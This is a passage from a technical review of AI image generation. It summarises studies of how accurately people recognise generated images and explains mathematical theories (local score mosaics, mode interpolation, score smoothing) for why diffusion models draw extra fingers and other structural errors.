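Accuracy on photographs also rose from 72 to 77 per cent in the first five seconds, but then levelled off. Viewers using the extra time to look for defects would explain this. Photographs seldom contain any, so more searching soon stops helping, while a generated image may have a malformed buckle that takes ten seconds to find. Viewers recognised one image as generated 27 per cent of the time after one second, but 70 per cent after twenty.

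Across all viewing times, accuracy was 76 per cent on generated images and 74 per cent on photographs. These averages leave out 68 generated images and 4 photographs that more than 90 per cent of viewers had judged correctly, so accuracy on the full set was higher. Among the 15,205 visitors who judged at least ten pictures, 34 per cent got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with the 1 per cent expected from guessing.

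The generators were Midjourney 5 and 6, Adobe Firefly Image 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. All are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but looking longer may well also help people judge images from newer systems.

### Which defects and scenes escape notice

Kamali and colleagues labelled the defects in 218 images and compared accuracy across the three most common kinds. Functional defects, such as objects that could not work, were slightly harder to notice than the other two.

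| Kind of defect | Accuracy at 1 second | Accuracy at 5 seconds | Accuracy overall | Images with accuracy of 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 55% | 60% | 64.1% | 32.8% |
| Anatomical | 59% | 63% | 65.0% | 21.4% |
| Stylistic | 60% | 63% | 64.9% | 22.4% |

Average accuracy was nearly equal across the three kinds of defect, but for almost a third of the images with functional defects, accuracy was close to chance. When viewing time increased from one second to unlimited, accuracy improved by 18 per cent for functional defects and by 11 per cent for each of the other two kinds. Many images had several kinds of defect, which makes the comparison less clear.

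Visitors could also explain why they thought an image was generated, and they left 34,675 comments, which Kamali and colleagues sorted using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model. Anatomy came up in 61 per cent of comments and functional defects in only 21 per cent, although more of the images the researchers labelled had functional defects than had anatomical ones. The comparison is rough, because the comments cover all the images, including those with blatant errors that the researchers did not label.

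The same kind of defect can be much more visible in one image than in another. Viewers recognised a picture of three students with malformed fingers as generated 84 per cent of the time. Only 38 per cent of answers correctly identified a picture of a woman with a malformed hand, even though it also had an oddly shaped table, implausible wall panels and an unnaturally soft face. For a picture with a lopsided tennis racket, slack strings and a glitchy shirt pattern, the figure was 54 per cent.

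The type of scene made only a small difference to accuracy on generated images, which was 72.7 per cent for portraits, 77.2 for full-body pictures of one person, 76.2 for posed groups and 73.4 for candid groups. Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to recognise as generated because they offer more opportunities for error. The low accuracy for candid groups, the most complex scenes, does not fit this conclusion well. Dropping the easiest images may have hidden part of the effect of complexity if many of them showed groups.

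Portraits are overrepresented among the most convincing generated images. Sixteen per cent of portraits fell in the tenth of generated images that were hardest to tell from real photographs, compared with 3 per cent of posed groups. A portrait usually has a simple pose and a blurred background, and people are used to retouched skin in real portraits.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), more than 12,500 players of an online quiz made about 287,000 judgements, of which 62 per cent were correct. They did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes. This can be reconciled with Kamali's findings because all of Kamali's categories contained people. A face may offer fewer clues than a whole body but more than a hillside, whose parts can vary almost freely in number and shape.

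Human selection had a larger effect than scene type. The comparison described earlier matched 39 selected images with unselected ones from the same prompts. In 35 cases, viewers recognised the selected image as AI-generated less often than the average unselected one. The gap was 31 percentage points for selected images that viewers had recognised 30 to 50 per cent of the time, but only 4 points for those they had recognised more than 80 per cent of the time. Part of that contrast would appear even without skilled selection, because an unusually convincing image tends to look better than others from its prompt. The average gap was 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly.

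### Why a glance misses a wrong detail

Research on human vision suggests several reasons why people overlook visible defects. Most of the studies used photographs, letters or simple patterns, so applying their findings to generated images is largely inference.

People recognise the type of scene they are looking at almost immediately. In a 1996 experiment, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. Participants were right about 94 per cent of the time. Rough shapes, colours and their arrangement are probably enough for this judgement. A good generator gets these right, and a sixth finger barely changes them.

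Kamali's results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it, because one second is fifty times as long as Thorpe's flash and gives viewers time to look at three or four places in the picture. A proper test would show viewers generated images for a few hundredths of a second and check whether they can name the scene but miss the defect.

A second limit on noticing defects is that people see fine detail only in a central region about two degrees across, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. In 2009, Balas, Nakano and Rosenholtz proposed that the visual system represents the rest of the scene with summary statistics. These record which edge directions, sizes and spacings occur together in a patch, but not exactly where each edge lies. The patches are larger farther from the point of gaze. To test this, they made scrambled images with the same statistics as groups of letters.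 The letter groups people found hard to identify at the edge of vision were largely those whose scrambled versions were hard to identify when viewed directly.

A common rule of thumb is that neighbouring shapes interfere with one another when the gap between them is less than about half their distance from the point of gaze. Fingers 5 millimetres apart on a screen 60 centimetres away are separated by about half a degree, so they start to interfere once the viewer looks more than about one degree to the side. If the viewer looks at a face five degrees away from the hand, shapes within 2.5 degrees of each other interfere, which includes most of the hand. The viewer then sees only several parallel, skin-coloured bars with nails at the ends, an impression that could come from six fingers as well as five.

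Testing whether people miss defects in generated images when the defects fall outside their central vision would require controlling where they look. Eye-tracking studies have so far addressed other questions. For example, *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024) recorded where people looked on real and generated faces and found that they put more effort into inspecting the real ones. This is consistent with viewers searching until they find a defect or give up, but it does not show whether they missed any outside their central vision.

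Change blindness, the failure to notice a large change between two views of a scene, shows that people can fail to examine a clearly visible object. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark demonstrated this in 1997 by alternating two versions of a photograph with a brief blank between them. People took 4.7 seconds on average to find a change to an object of central interest and 10.9 seconds for one of marginal interest. Without the blank, the change drew their attention, and they found it in about a second. People evidently do not store a detailed copy of the whole picture, and have to attend to an object to know what it looks like.

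This explanation is the least direct of the three because a generated image does not change, so viewers have to compare a buckle with what they know about buckles rather than with an earlier view of the same one. Still, the difference between central and marginal objects resembles Kamali's finding that extra viewing time helps people most with functional defects, which often lie away from the main subject.

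### Why fingers and letters stand out

Every viewer can recognize a wrong number of fingers because they know exactly how many a hand should have. Spelling is similar, at least for someone who reads the language. There is no such rule for where a backpack strap should go, so a viewer who sees one disappear into a jacket can suppose it continues underneath. To be sure the strap is wrong, the viewer would have to know how that kind of backpack is made.

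Viewers can check a hand or a piece of lettering for defects by looking at it alone. But a defective shadow can look plausible by itself, so they have to compare it with other shadows or with a light source that may lie outside the picture. Few people would do this unprompted.

People are fairly good at noticing shadow errors when asked to look for them, as the side-by-side test by Morita and colleagues showed. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be knowing when to check, though even a careful viewer may miss subtle errors, such as those Farid measured with drawn lines.

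Where people look and what they have heard about AI images probably add to the difference. Viewers tend to look at faces and hands in pictures of people, and to read any lettering. News stories and jokes have also taught the public that generated hands are often wrong, so suspicious viewers look there first. This could explain why the comments in Kamali's experiment were most often about anatomy, even though accuracy was almost the same for anatomical and functional defects.

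The evidence on how well people notice defects is better for fingers than for letters. Kamali's figures for functional defects group garbled text, such as a shirt slogan, with other errors, such as a slack guitar string. Large, scrambled letters are probably easy to notice, but a single swapped letter in a long word is not.

### Accuracy on newer generators

Accuracy on images from 2025 ranges from barely above chance to 85 per cent, depending on the images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports the lowest accuracy. It tested 165 people in 233 sessions of 20 images each. Average accuracy was 53.76 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point, which is slightly better than guessing. People correctly identified 55.76 per cent of the photographs and 51.78 per cent of the generated images.

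Pavão generated the images with Midjourney 7, using the captions of real photographs as prompts. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, arguing that people who post generated pictures online do the same. The set contained only 120 images, all of men or women, and accuracy on individual images ranged from 26 to 87 per cent.

People took 7.3 seconds per image on average, and their answers were more accurate when they looked longer. Fast answers were close to random, and answers were more often right than wrong mainly when people took more than about 15 seconds. Unlike Kamali, Pavão let people choose how long to look, so more careful or more skilled participants taking longer may partly explain this pattern. Practice had little effect, since accuracy was already 53.3 per cent in people's first sessions.

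Das reports a similar rate for US adults in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. They recognised about 71 per cent of images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated, but only 54 per cent of images from models released since 2025.

Kim and Kim (2026) got a very different result in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, with average accuracy of 85.2 per cent. Between August 2025 and January 2026, they showed 1,664 people in their twenties to sixties 20 portraits, some real and some generated by OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports accuracy of 80.4 per cent for the ChatGPT-4o images and 88.9 per cent for the Imagen 3 images.

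The clues Kim and Kim's participants reported help to explain the gap. According to the reanalysis, 69 per cent relied on a painting-like appearance and 65 per cent on texture, compared with 43 per cent who looked at the eyes. Among phone users, those who relied on texture scored 4 percentage points higher than otherwise similar people who did not. So these portraits apparently had a recognisable look, which is a failure of perceptual plausibility, whereas Pavão chose images without such a look. Neither result provides much evidence about structural correctness.

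Screen size may also matter, since small defects are harder to see on a small screen. Participants on computers scored 3.65 points higher than those on phones. Accuracy also fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones but only 0.23 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over 40 years. People chose their own devices, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

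People do worse than chance at identifying some generated faces. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller et al., 2023) tested faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). This older type of generator makes an image in one pass and is trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as photographs. Viewers judged StyleGAN2's white faces to be human more often than real white faces. The generated faces were unusually average, and viewers took this as a sign that they were real.

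In a University of Florida brain-scanning study, 126 people aged 18 to 89 rated how real 80 faces looked, half of them generated (Liu, 2026, in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*). People of all ages rated the generated faces as more real than the real ones. Viewing generated faces also produced less activity in the anterior insula, a brain region the researchers link to noticing suspicious information. The bias was stronger in older people, but their activity in this region did not differ significantly from that of younger people, so the scans do not explain the age difference.

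These results concern faces that may have no structural defect, but they show why an odd-looking detail is an unreliable clue. Real faces have crooked noses and uneven eyes, so viewers who treat every oddity as a defect will reject real photographs while accepting smooth, symmetrical fakes.

### Training viewers

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) used this averageness to train viewers. Their 45 participants rated about 100 faces on six overall qualities and were told which faces were generated. They had to work out for themselves that generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

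Participants took tests before and after the training, with faces that the training had not included. In one test they had to pick out a generated face shown with two real ones. *People can learn to spot AI faces*, by Dawel, Mah and colleagues, reports that average accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

Guessing gives 33 per cent in this test. If people know the answer in a share k of the trials and guess in the others, then

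accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 3

Training doubled accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent and raised k sevenfold, from 0.10 to 0.70. Every participant improved. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the explanation, and the gains also appeared in an online version and in a Canadian replication.

All the faces came from StyleGAN3, a later version of the same GAN, and the researchers have no evidence yet on whether the training works for other generators or how long its effect lasts. The training also does not teach people to find defects, so someone who uses it to recognise a flawless generated face can still overlook a misshapen ear.

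Training on the defects themselves has had more mixed results. In an experiment by Gray and colleagues (2025), *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, some participants received five minutes of instruction on errors such as misaligned teeth, odd hairlines and mismatched ears. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that typical viewers recognised 31 per cent of generated faces without training and 51 per cent with it. For super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, the figures were 41 and 64 per cent.

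Meike Ramon, a face-processing researcher who reviewed the study, pointed out that those gains come from comparing different people, tested straight after the lesson, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. Lessons about specific errors may also go out of date. Macdonald (2026), in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*, notes that a software update or even a different prompt can remove such clues.

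Teaching people about defects can also make them too suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Their own study of 32 US intelligence analysts found the opposite pattern. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson on the five kinds of defect, and then judged 40 more. Half saw the two sets of images in reverse order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not be mistaken for an effect of the lesson.

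After the lesson, the analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). The gain was 14.2 points on photographs, which made up about half the images, so it must have been only about 4 points on generated images. Perhaps the analysts learned what real generation errors look like and stopped worrying about harmless oddities. However, the study had no group that skipped the lesson, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

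### Recognising a fake without finding the defect

Nearly all of these experiments told people that some pictures were fake. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) notes that such studies typically use fixed sets of images and explicit evaluation tasks. A person scrolling through holiday pictures has no such task and may never wonder whether any are fake. The warning also changes how people answer. At the start of Kamali's experiment, visitors called 63 per cent of the pictures fake, though this bias shrank after they got feedback on a few.

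Warnings make viewers look more observant than they are in daily life. But researchers also removed many images with obvious defects before viewers saw them, which makes viewers look less observant. Nobody has measured both effects in one experiment, so the accuracy figures cannot show how often people notice defects during ordinary browsing.

A correct answer also does not show that the viewer found a defect. Suppose viewers find some genuine clue in a share d of the generated images, and call the others fake as often as they wrongly call a photograph fake, a rate f. Then

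accuracy on generated images = d + (1 − d) · f

When viewers in Kamali's experiment saw images for one second, accuracy on generated images was 72 per cent and f was 28 per cent, which gives d = 0.61. The same calculation for Pavão's images gives about 0.14. These are rough estimates, because people's answers don't divide neatly into those based on clues and those that are guesses. And d counts every kind of clue, including ones that aren't structural errors, such as the painterly look that was the most common clue in Kim and Kim's portraits. The share of images in which viewers found a structural error must therefore be lower than d.

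Viewers' comments are more direct evidence of what people notice, but commenting was optional in Kamali's study, and the researchers did not check whether each comment named a real defect in the image. Asking people to mark the faulty spot would allow that check. To learn what people notice unprompted, researchers could show one group a generated picture with a six-fingered hand and another group the same picture with the hand repaired, give both an unrelated task, and only afterwards ask whether anything had looked wrong. The result would matter for training generators as well as for detecting fakes, because developers use quick human ratings in training, and raters cannot penalise defects they overlook.

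## Mathematical explanations: local decisions and smoothed probabilities

Two main mathematical theories address why diffusion models draw errors such as a sixth finger, which raters' oversights cannot explain. In the local theory, a network computes each part of an image mostly from nearby pixels, so distant parts may not fit together. In the smoothing theory, a network learns a blurred version of the score function, which leaves some probability on images that lie between the correct ones. Neither theory covers autoregressive generators.

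### The exact score only reproduces training images

The local theory comes from Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They start from the fact that the exact score has a simple formula when the set of training images is finite. If the training images are y₁, y₂ and so on, and x is the noisy image at step t, the exact score is

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√ᾱₜ · yᵢ − x) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

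Each term pulls x towards one training image, scaled by √ᾱₜ because noising also shrinks the image. The weight wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy copy of yᵢ:

wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ · yᵢ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ · yⱼ‖² / 2(1 − ᾱₜ))

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences over the whole image.

Suppose this sum is 0.5 for one training image and 0.7 for another. Early in sampling, when the noise variance 1 − ᾱₜ is 0.9, the weights are about 0.53 and 0.47, so x moves towards a mixture of the two. Late in sampling, when the variance is 0.01, the weight of the more distant image is about 0.00005. Moving closer to an image also raises that image's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. Sampling therefore ends at a single training image.

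Real diffusion models do produce new pictures, so they must learn something other than this exact score. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that all of the models' originality comes from imperfect learning. But new pictures need not contain errors. A network that had learned the score for hands in general, and not just for a few thousand photographs, would draw new hands with the right number of fingers. Whether real networks draw extra fingers depends on how they depart from the exact score.

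### Local scores and patch mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design imposes locality, meaning that the output at a pixel depends only on a window around it, and translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. An equivariant network has no direct information about where in the picture a pixel lies.

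They then derived the most accurate score possible under these restrictions. With locality alone, the result is the local score (LS) model. Its value at pixel p is

s(x)ₚ = Σᵢ wᵢ,ₚ(x) · (√ᾱₜ · yᵢ,ₚ − xₚ) / (1 − ᾱₜ)

The weight wᵢ,ₚ has the same form as before, but it sums the squared differences only over the window around p. A training image therefore has a separate weight at each pixel in the LS model, instead of the single weight for the whole picture that it has in the exact score. This means one corner of the picture can move towards one training image while the opposite corner moves towards another.

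Adding equivariance gives the equivariant local score (ELS) model. It compares the window with patches from every position in every training image, so a patch from the left of one photograph can appear on the right of a new picture. A model with equivariance but not locality could only produce shifted copies of whole training images.

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if sampling converges as the noise disappears, every pixel in the finished image equals the centre of the available training patch that most closely matches the pixel's surroundings. They call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic. Neighbouring windows overlap, so their patches have to be consistent with each other, but patches farther apart than the size of a window don't have to be.

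Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. The exact score can only produce those two images. The local models can produce any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. This allows a black stripe two pixels wide on a white background, because six of the nine pixels in each black pixel's window are black, but not a stripe one pixel wide, because only three of the nine are. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the size of the picture, and nearly all of them mix black and white, although each training image is a single colour.

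### Garments with extra sleeves

The window starts wide and shrinks as sampling removes noise. Kamb and Ganguli found this by measuring how strongly a trained network's output at the centre pixel responded to each input pixel. They set the window size in their formulas to match the networks at each noise level, and fitted nothing else. For roughly the last 30% of sampling, the window was less than about five pixels wide.

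They trained several networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothes. The networks produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe. When the ELS model started from the same noise, it produced the same errors.

The theory suggests how a third sleeve could form. Early on, the model uses a wide window to set the rough layout, but the picture is still so noisy that a faint bright band beside a shirt could become either a sleeve or background. By the time the details form, the window around the band has shrunk to a few pixels and contains only an edge or a bit of fabric. The training images contain thousands of similar patches from real sleeves, so each update makes the band more like a sleeve. The two existing sleeves lie outside the window, so they don't affect the update.

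This would also explain why the extra sleeve looks convincing, since each small piece of it closely matches a piece of a real sleeve. The theory fits Borji's observation that generators struggle with teeth and keyboards, where patches from different positions look alike. It could explain why the floor and the counter in Farid's kitchens each had nearly correct perspective but did not match each other. But these explanations are extrapolations from tests on much smaller images.

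### Tests against trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formulas and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two finished images. They measured the match by r², which is 1 for identical images and 0 for a prediction no better than the average pixel value. For the best network on each of four datasets, they report median values between 0.94 and 0.96, although some individual results they give are as low as 0.89. The datasets contained handwritten digits, clothes, small colour photographs (CIFAR10) and celebrity faces.

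On the faces, the LS model described the U-Net, one type of network, better than the ELS model did. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places in all these photographs, and a U-Net's window can reach the edges of the picture, so the network can detect each pixel's position.

None of these networks had self-attention, which lets every position in an image draw on every other position. Most diffusion models include it. When Kamb and Ganguli tested the ELS model on a CIFAR10 network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77. The exact-score model, which can only return training images, scored 0.48 on the same pictures, so the ELS model still predicted part of the result. In the largest group of pictures, the network's output resembled the ELS mosaic but contained a more coherent object, often against a smoother background.

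Other researchers found a poorer match. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, refitted Kamb and Ganguli's model to a CIFAR10 network without attention and got an average r² of 0.30, compared with 0.85 when a second network, trained from a different random start, was used to predict the first. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, got 0.58 for the LS model and 0.66 for the ELS model on CIFAR10, compared with 0.93 for a second network. Their own improved patch model reached 0.76. The three teams used different networks and fitting procedures, which may partly explain why their results differ.

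The Wiener filter, a much simpler method, did about as well. It is a linear denoiser that uses only the average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its r² was 0.72 in Niedoba and colleagues' test, higher than both of Kamb and Ganguli's models, and 0.41 in Lukoianov and colleagues' test. A Wiener filter copies no patches, so a high r² cannot by itself show that a network builds mosaics. r² mainly reflects how well a method reproduces large light and dark areas. The three-legged trousers are more specific evidence for the local theory, but these examples don't show how often the theory's predictions match the network's output.

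The patch models may also be too local. Niedoba and colleagues found that these models' samples lacked global coherence, while the networks produced high-quality samples from the same noise. Real networks must therefore coordinate distant parts of an image better than the theory predicts.

It is unclear how far the theory applies to commercial generators, because they make larger images, follow prompts and often work on compressed versions of images. With a compression factor of 8, a window five positions wide would span 40 pixels, enough for two or three narrow fingers. A prompt also supplies the same information to every part of the picture.

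One result suggests that large prompted models also rely mainly on nearby information. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) restricted every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion to a window of 13 by 13 positions, and the model still produced coherent, good-looking images, though an image can look coherent and still contain a hand with six fingers. Information can also still cross the picture through many layers, especially the deeper ones, which use a coarser grid.

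### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution, while Lukoianov and colleagues attribute it to the training images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. If the second explanation is right, replacing convolutions with attention will not remove locality.

They support this with the Wiener filter, whose formula for centred data, apart from a scaling factor, is

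W = U · diag(λᵢ² / (λᵢ² + σ²)) · Uᵀ

The columns of U are patterns that the training images combine in varying amounts, λᵢ² is the variance of the images along pattern i, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, the filter keeps 90 per cent of a pattern whose variance is 9, but only 9 per cent of a pattern whose variance is 0.1. For varied photographs, the filter restores each pixel mainly from its neighbours, even though the formula does not require it to.

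Lukoianov and colleagues found similar patterns in a convolutional U-Net and in a diffusion transformer, a network whose attention layers connect all parts of the image. They then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 training image, in a colour chosen at random for each image. The average image stayed the same, but the pixels inside the W now varied together. A U-Net trained on these images used the whole W when restoring a pixel, even late in sampling, when its window would normally be small.

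On centred celebrity faces, the networks also used distant pixels, such as those in one eye when restoring the other. This may help explain why mismatched eyes became rare early on. Hands appear in many places and at many angles, so no fixed pair of pixels reliably belongs to two neighbouring fingers. Simple correlations would therefore do little to make a network compare one finger with the next. Lukoianov and colleagues did not test this, and their analysis leaves out more complex regularities that a large network could learn.

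In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that a network's design mainly serves to capture the locality in the data. Changes to training could therefore change locality too. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) reports that masking during training suppresses excessive correlations, which changes which pixels influence one another.

Network design probably still matters. In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the local theory to a convolutional network with a final self-attention layer. Their theory suggests that attention arranges local features consistently across the whole image, and they confirmed this on a purpose-built dataset. However, a network may learn to use attention this way only if doing so lowers its error on the training images.

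### Mode interpolation

The smoothing theory concerns gaps between groups of correct images. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, such as a cluster of similar images. Aithal and colleagues call it mode interpolation when a model generates samples between two modes, where the real distribution has almost no probability.

The simplest case has two narrow peaks on a line. Suppose the data are single numbers, half of them close to 1 and half close to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around each peak. Let u be the distance from the midpoint, 1.5. For peaks at a distance m on either side with standard deviation s, the exact score is

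score(u) = (m · tanh(m · u / s²) − u) / s²

With m = 0.5 and s = 0.05, the score changes from about −189 at u = −0.01, a strong pull to the left, to about +189 at u = +0.01, a strong pull to the right. The probability density at the midpoint is about 4 × 10⁻²² times that at the peaks, so a sample should practically never occur there.

Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions and have trouble with such jumps. If a network spread this one evenly over a distance of 0.2, its score at u = 0.01 would be about 19 instead of 189. A sample there would move away from the midpoint at a tenth of the correct speed and could still be in the gap when sampling ended.

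Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from a distribution with three peaks, at 1, 2 and 3, and generated 100 million samples. Some fell between neighbouring peaks, where there were no training data. These samples became rarer with more training data, more steps and more distance between the peaks. In a similar test with 25 peaks on a square grid, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

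They also ran the sampler with the true score instead of the learned one, and no in-between samples appeared. This is strong evidence that the learned score caused the errors in these simple cases. Plots showed the network smoothing the jumps during roughly the last 20 of 1,000 steps, when little noise remains and the peaks are narrow.

### From points to shapes and hands

This explanation is harder to apply to images. Averaging two photographs of hands pixel by pixel gives a double exposure rather than a crisp sixth finger. Aithal and colleagues therefore propose that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation of an image.

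To study this, the researchers made images with three columns. The first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the generated images did. When they mapped the network's internal activity onto a plane, images with squares at both top and bottom lay between those with a square only at the top and those with one only at the bottom.

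This fits mode interpolation, but such maps can distort distances. The local theory could also explain the duplicates, since two distant parts of a column could each develop a square independently.

Aithal and colleagues also trained a generator on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing or extra fingers, up to eight in total. This doesn't show that an eight-fingered hand lies between two modes, because nobody has identified which modes those would be.

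They used the smoothing theory to build a filter for faulty images. At every step, the estimated noise implies a prediction of the finished image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

The trajectory-variance filter measures how much this prediction varies over a chosen range of steps and discards the images with the most variation. The idea is that a sample caught between two modes keeps changing direction.

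| Generated data | Faulty samples removed | Correct samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from three peaks | 95% | 98% |
| Points from 25 peaks | 96% | 95% |
| Triangles, squares and pentagons | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hand test used 88 images of correct hands and 40 of faulty ones. At the rates in the table, the filter would reduce the share of faulty hands from 31 to about 10 per cent, but it would also discard about 17 correct ones. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* later tested the filter on 128 hands from another model. The filter again separated correct from faulty images well, although one based on local intrinsic dimension did better.

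The filter's success is only weak evidence for mode interpolation, because under the local theory, a faint band that could become either a sleeve or background might also make the prediction unstable.

Errors can also build up if developers train generators on generated images. Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on the previous model's output, and the share of images with duplicate shapes rose rapidly. In the grid test, the 25 peaks had almost merged into one by the twentieth generation. Removing high-variance samples before each round slowed the decline.

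### A bound on leaked probability

In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) tested the smoothing theory with networks trained on three narrow peaks. They made the learned score smoother, either by penalising large network weights or by using less training data. Both changes produced more samples between the peaks.

They also derived a minimum for the probability density that a model assigns to a point x outside the region of likely images:

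p(x) ≥ C · exp(−S · δ − L · δ² / 2)

C is the lowest density at the edge of that region, and δ is the distance from the edge to x. S is an upper limit on the size of the score, and L is the largest rate at which the score changes with distance.

The score is the slope of the log probability. If its size is at most S at the edge and grows by at most L per unit of distance outwards, it is at most S + L · r at distance r. Adding up this limit from distance 0 to δ shows that the log probability can fall by at most S · δ + L · δ² / 2, which gives the formula. If S limited the score everywhere, the L term would be unnecessary and the bound would simplify to C · exp(−S · δ).

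For example, if S = 10 and δ = 0.5, the density at x is at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times C when L = 100, but this minimum falls to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵⁷ times C when L = 1,000. A smooth score therefore guarantees that the model assigns some probability to implausible images.

The bound does not fully explain actual errors. A lower minimum makes less leakage possible but does not guarantee it. L also measures the steepest change anywhere, so a network with a large L can still be too smooth in the relevant gap.

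### Training with a steeper score

Bhosale and colleagues address this with Variance-Guided Score Modulation (VSM), which adds a penalty during training when the score changes too gradually. If J is the rate of change of the score, the penalty is 1 / (‖J‖² + c), where c is a small constant. Computing J exactly for a whole image would take too long, so they estimate it from the variance that the network predicts for each denoising step. They take a small predicted variance to mean that the score changes steeply.

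The penalty has a weight of ρ / √(1 − ᾱₜ), where ρ sets its overall strength. The weight increases as the noise falls. With Ho and colleagues' noise levels, it is three times as large at step 100 as at step 500. Bhosale and colleagues found that errors fell as ρ increased, but rose again when the penalty became strong enough to interfere with the model's learning to remove noise.

They tested VSM on several kinds of image, including two new datasets with strict rules. One contains playing cards whose symbols must match their value, and the other contains chessboards whose positions must be legal. The table shows the share of faulty images.

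| Images | Type of generator | Without VSM | With VSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles, squares and pentagons | Pixel | 29.5% | 3.0% |
| Playing cards | Pixel | 22.4% | 2.3% |
| Chessboards | Pixel | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Chessboards | Latent | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Hands | Pixel | 23.3% | 5.2% |
| Hands | Latent | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Hands | Latent with text prompts | 29.5% | 21.2% |

The size of the improvement for hands is uncertain because the paper's results differ. In the table, the error rate falls by almost four fifths. In another comparison, it falls by about half, from 11.0 per cent for the pixel generator to 5.0 per cent with VSM.

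VSM improved hands and chessboards less in latent generators, which work on compressed codes, than in pixel generators. This matters in practice because many released systems are latent. Bhosale and colleagues did reduce faulty hands from 25.7 to 19.7 per cent by adding VSM while adapting an existing latent model.

These results support the smoothing theory, because VSM also brought the learned score closer to the true one on the simple peaks and on hands. However, VSM also trains the network toward predicting a smaller variance, and a smaller predicted variance makes the sampler add less fresh noise. Some of the improvement could come from this reduction in noise. Running the original network with its variance reduced by the same amount would test this.

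Kamb and Ganguli's analysis implies that a score too close to the exact score of the training set could also lead to copying. Bhosale and colleagues checked for this by comparing the legal chessboards they generated with the training positions. With VSM, a larger share of all generated boards was legal and new.

They also used generated cards as extra training data. They began with 90,000 images, and in each round generated 15,000 more, discarded the faulty ones and retrained on the enlarged set. The error rate fell from 8.0 per cent in the first round to 1.1 per cent in the sixth. The decline that Aithal and colleagues reported is therefore not inevitable when a reliable check exists. A simple program can check cards, but no equally reliable program exists for ordinary photographs.

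### Telling the theories apart

The theories have different implications for which changes to a generator should reduce structural errors.

| Change | Local theory | Smoothing theory |
|---|---|---|
| Adding attention | Fewer errors, if the training images reward the use of distant pixels | Fewer errors only if attention helps the network learn a steeper score |
| A larger network | Little change unless the window widens | Fewer errors, because the network can represent sharper jumps |
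| More training images of the same kind | Little change | Fewer errors |
| More sampling steps | Better agreement between neighbouring parts only | Fewer errors |

Attention made the CIFAR10 images more coherent, but it does not guarantee correct structure. Latent diffusion models normally include attention, but Bhosale and colleagues' latent models still produced faulty hands in about 20 to 30 per cent of images before VSM.

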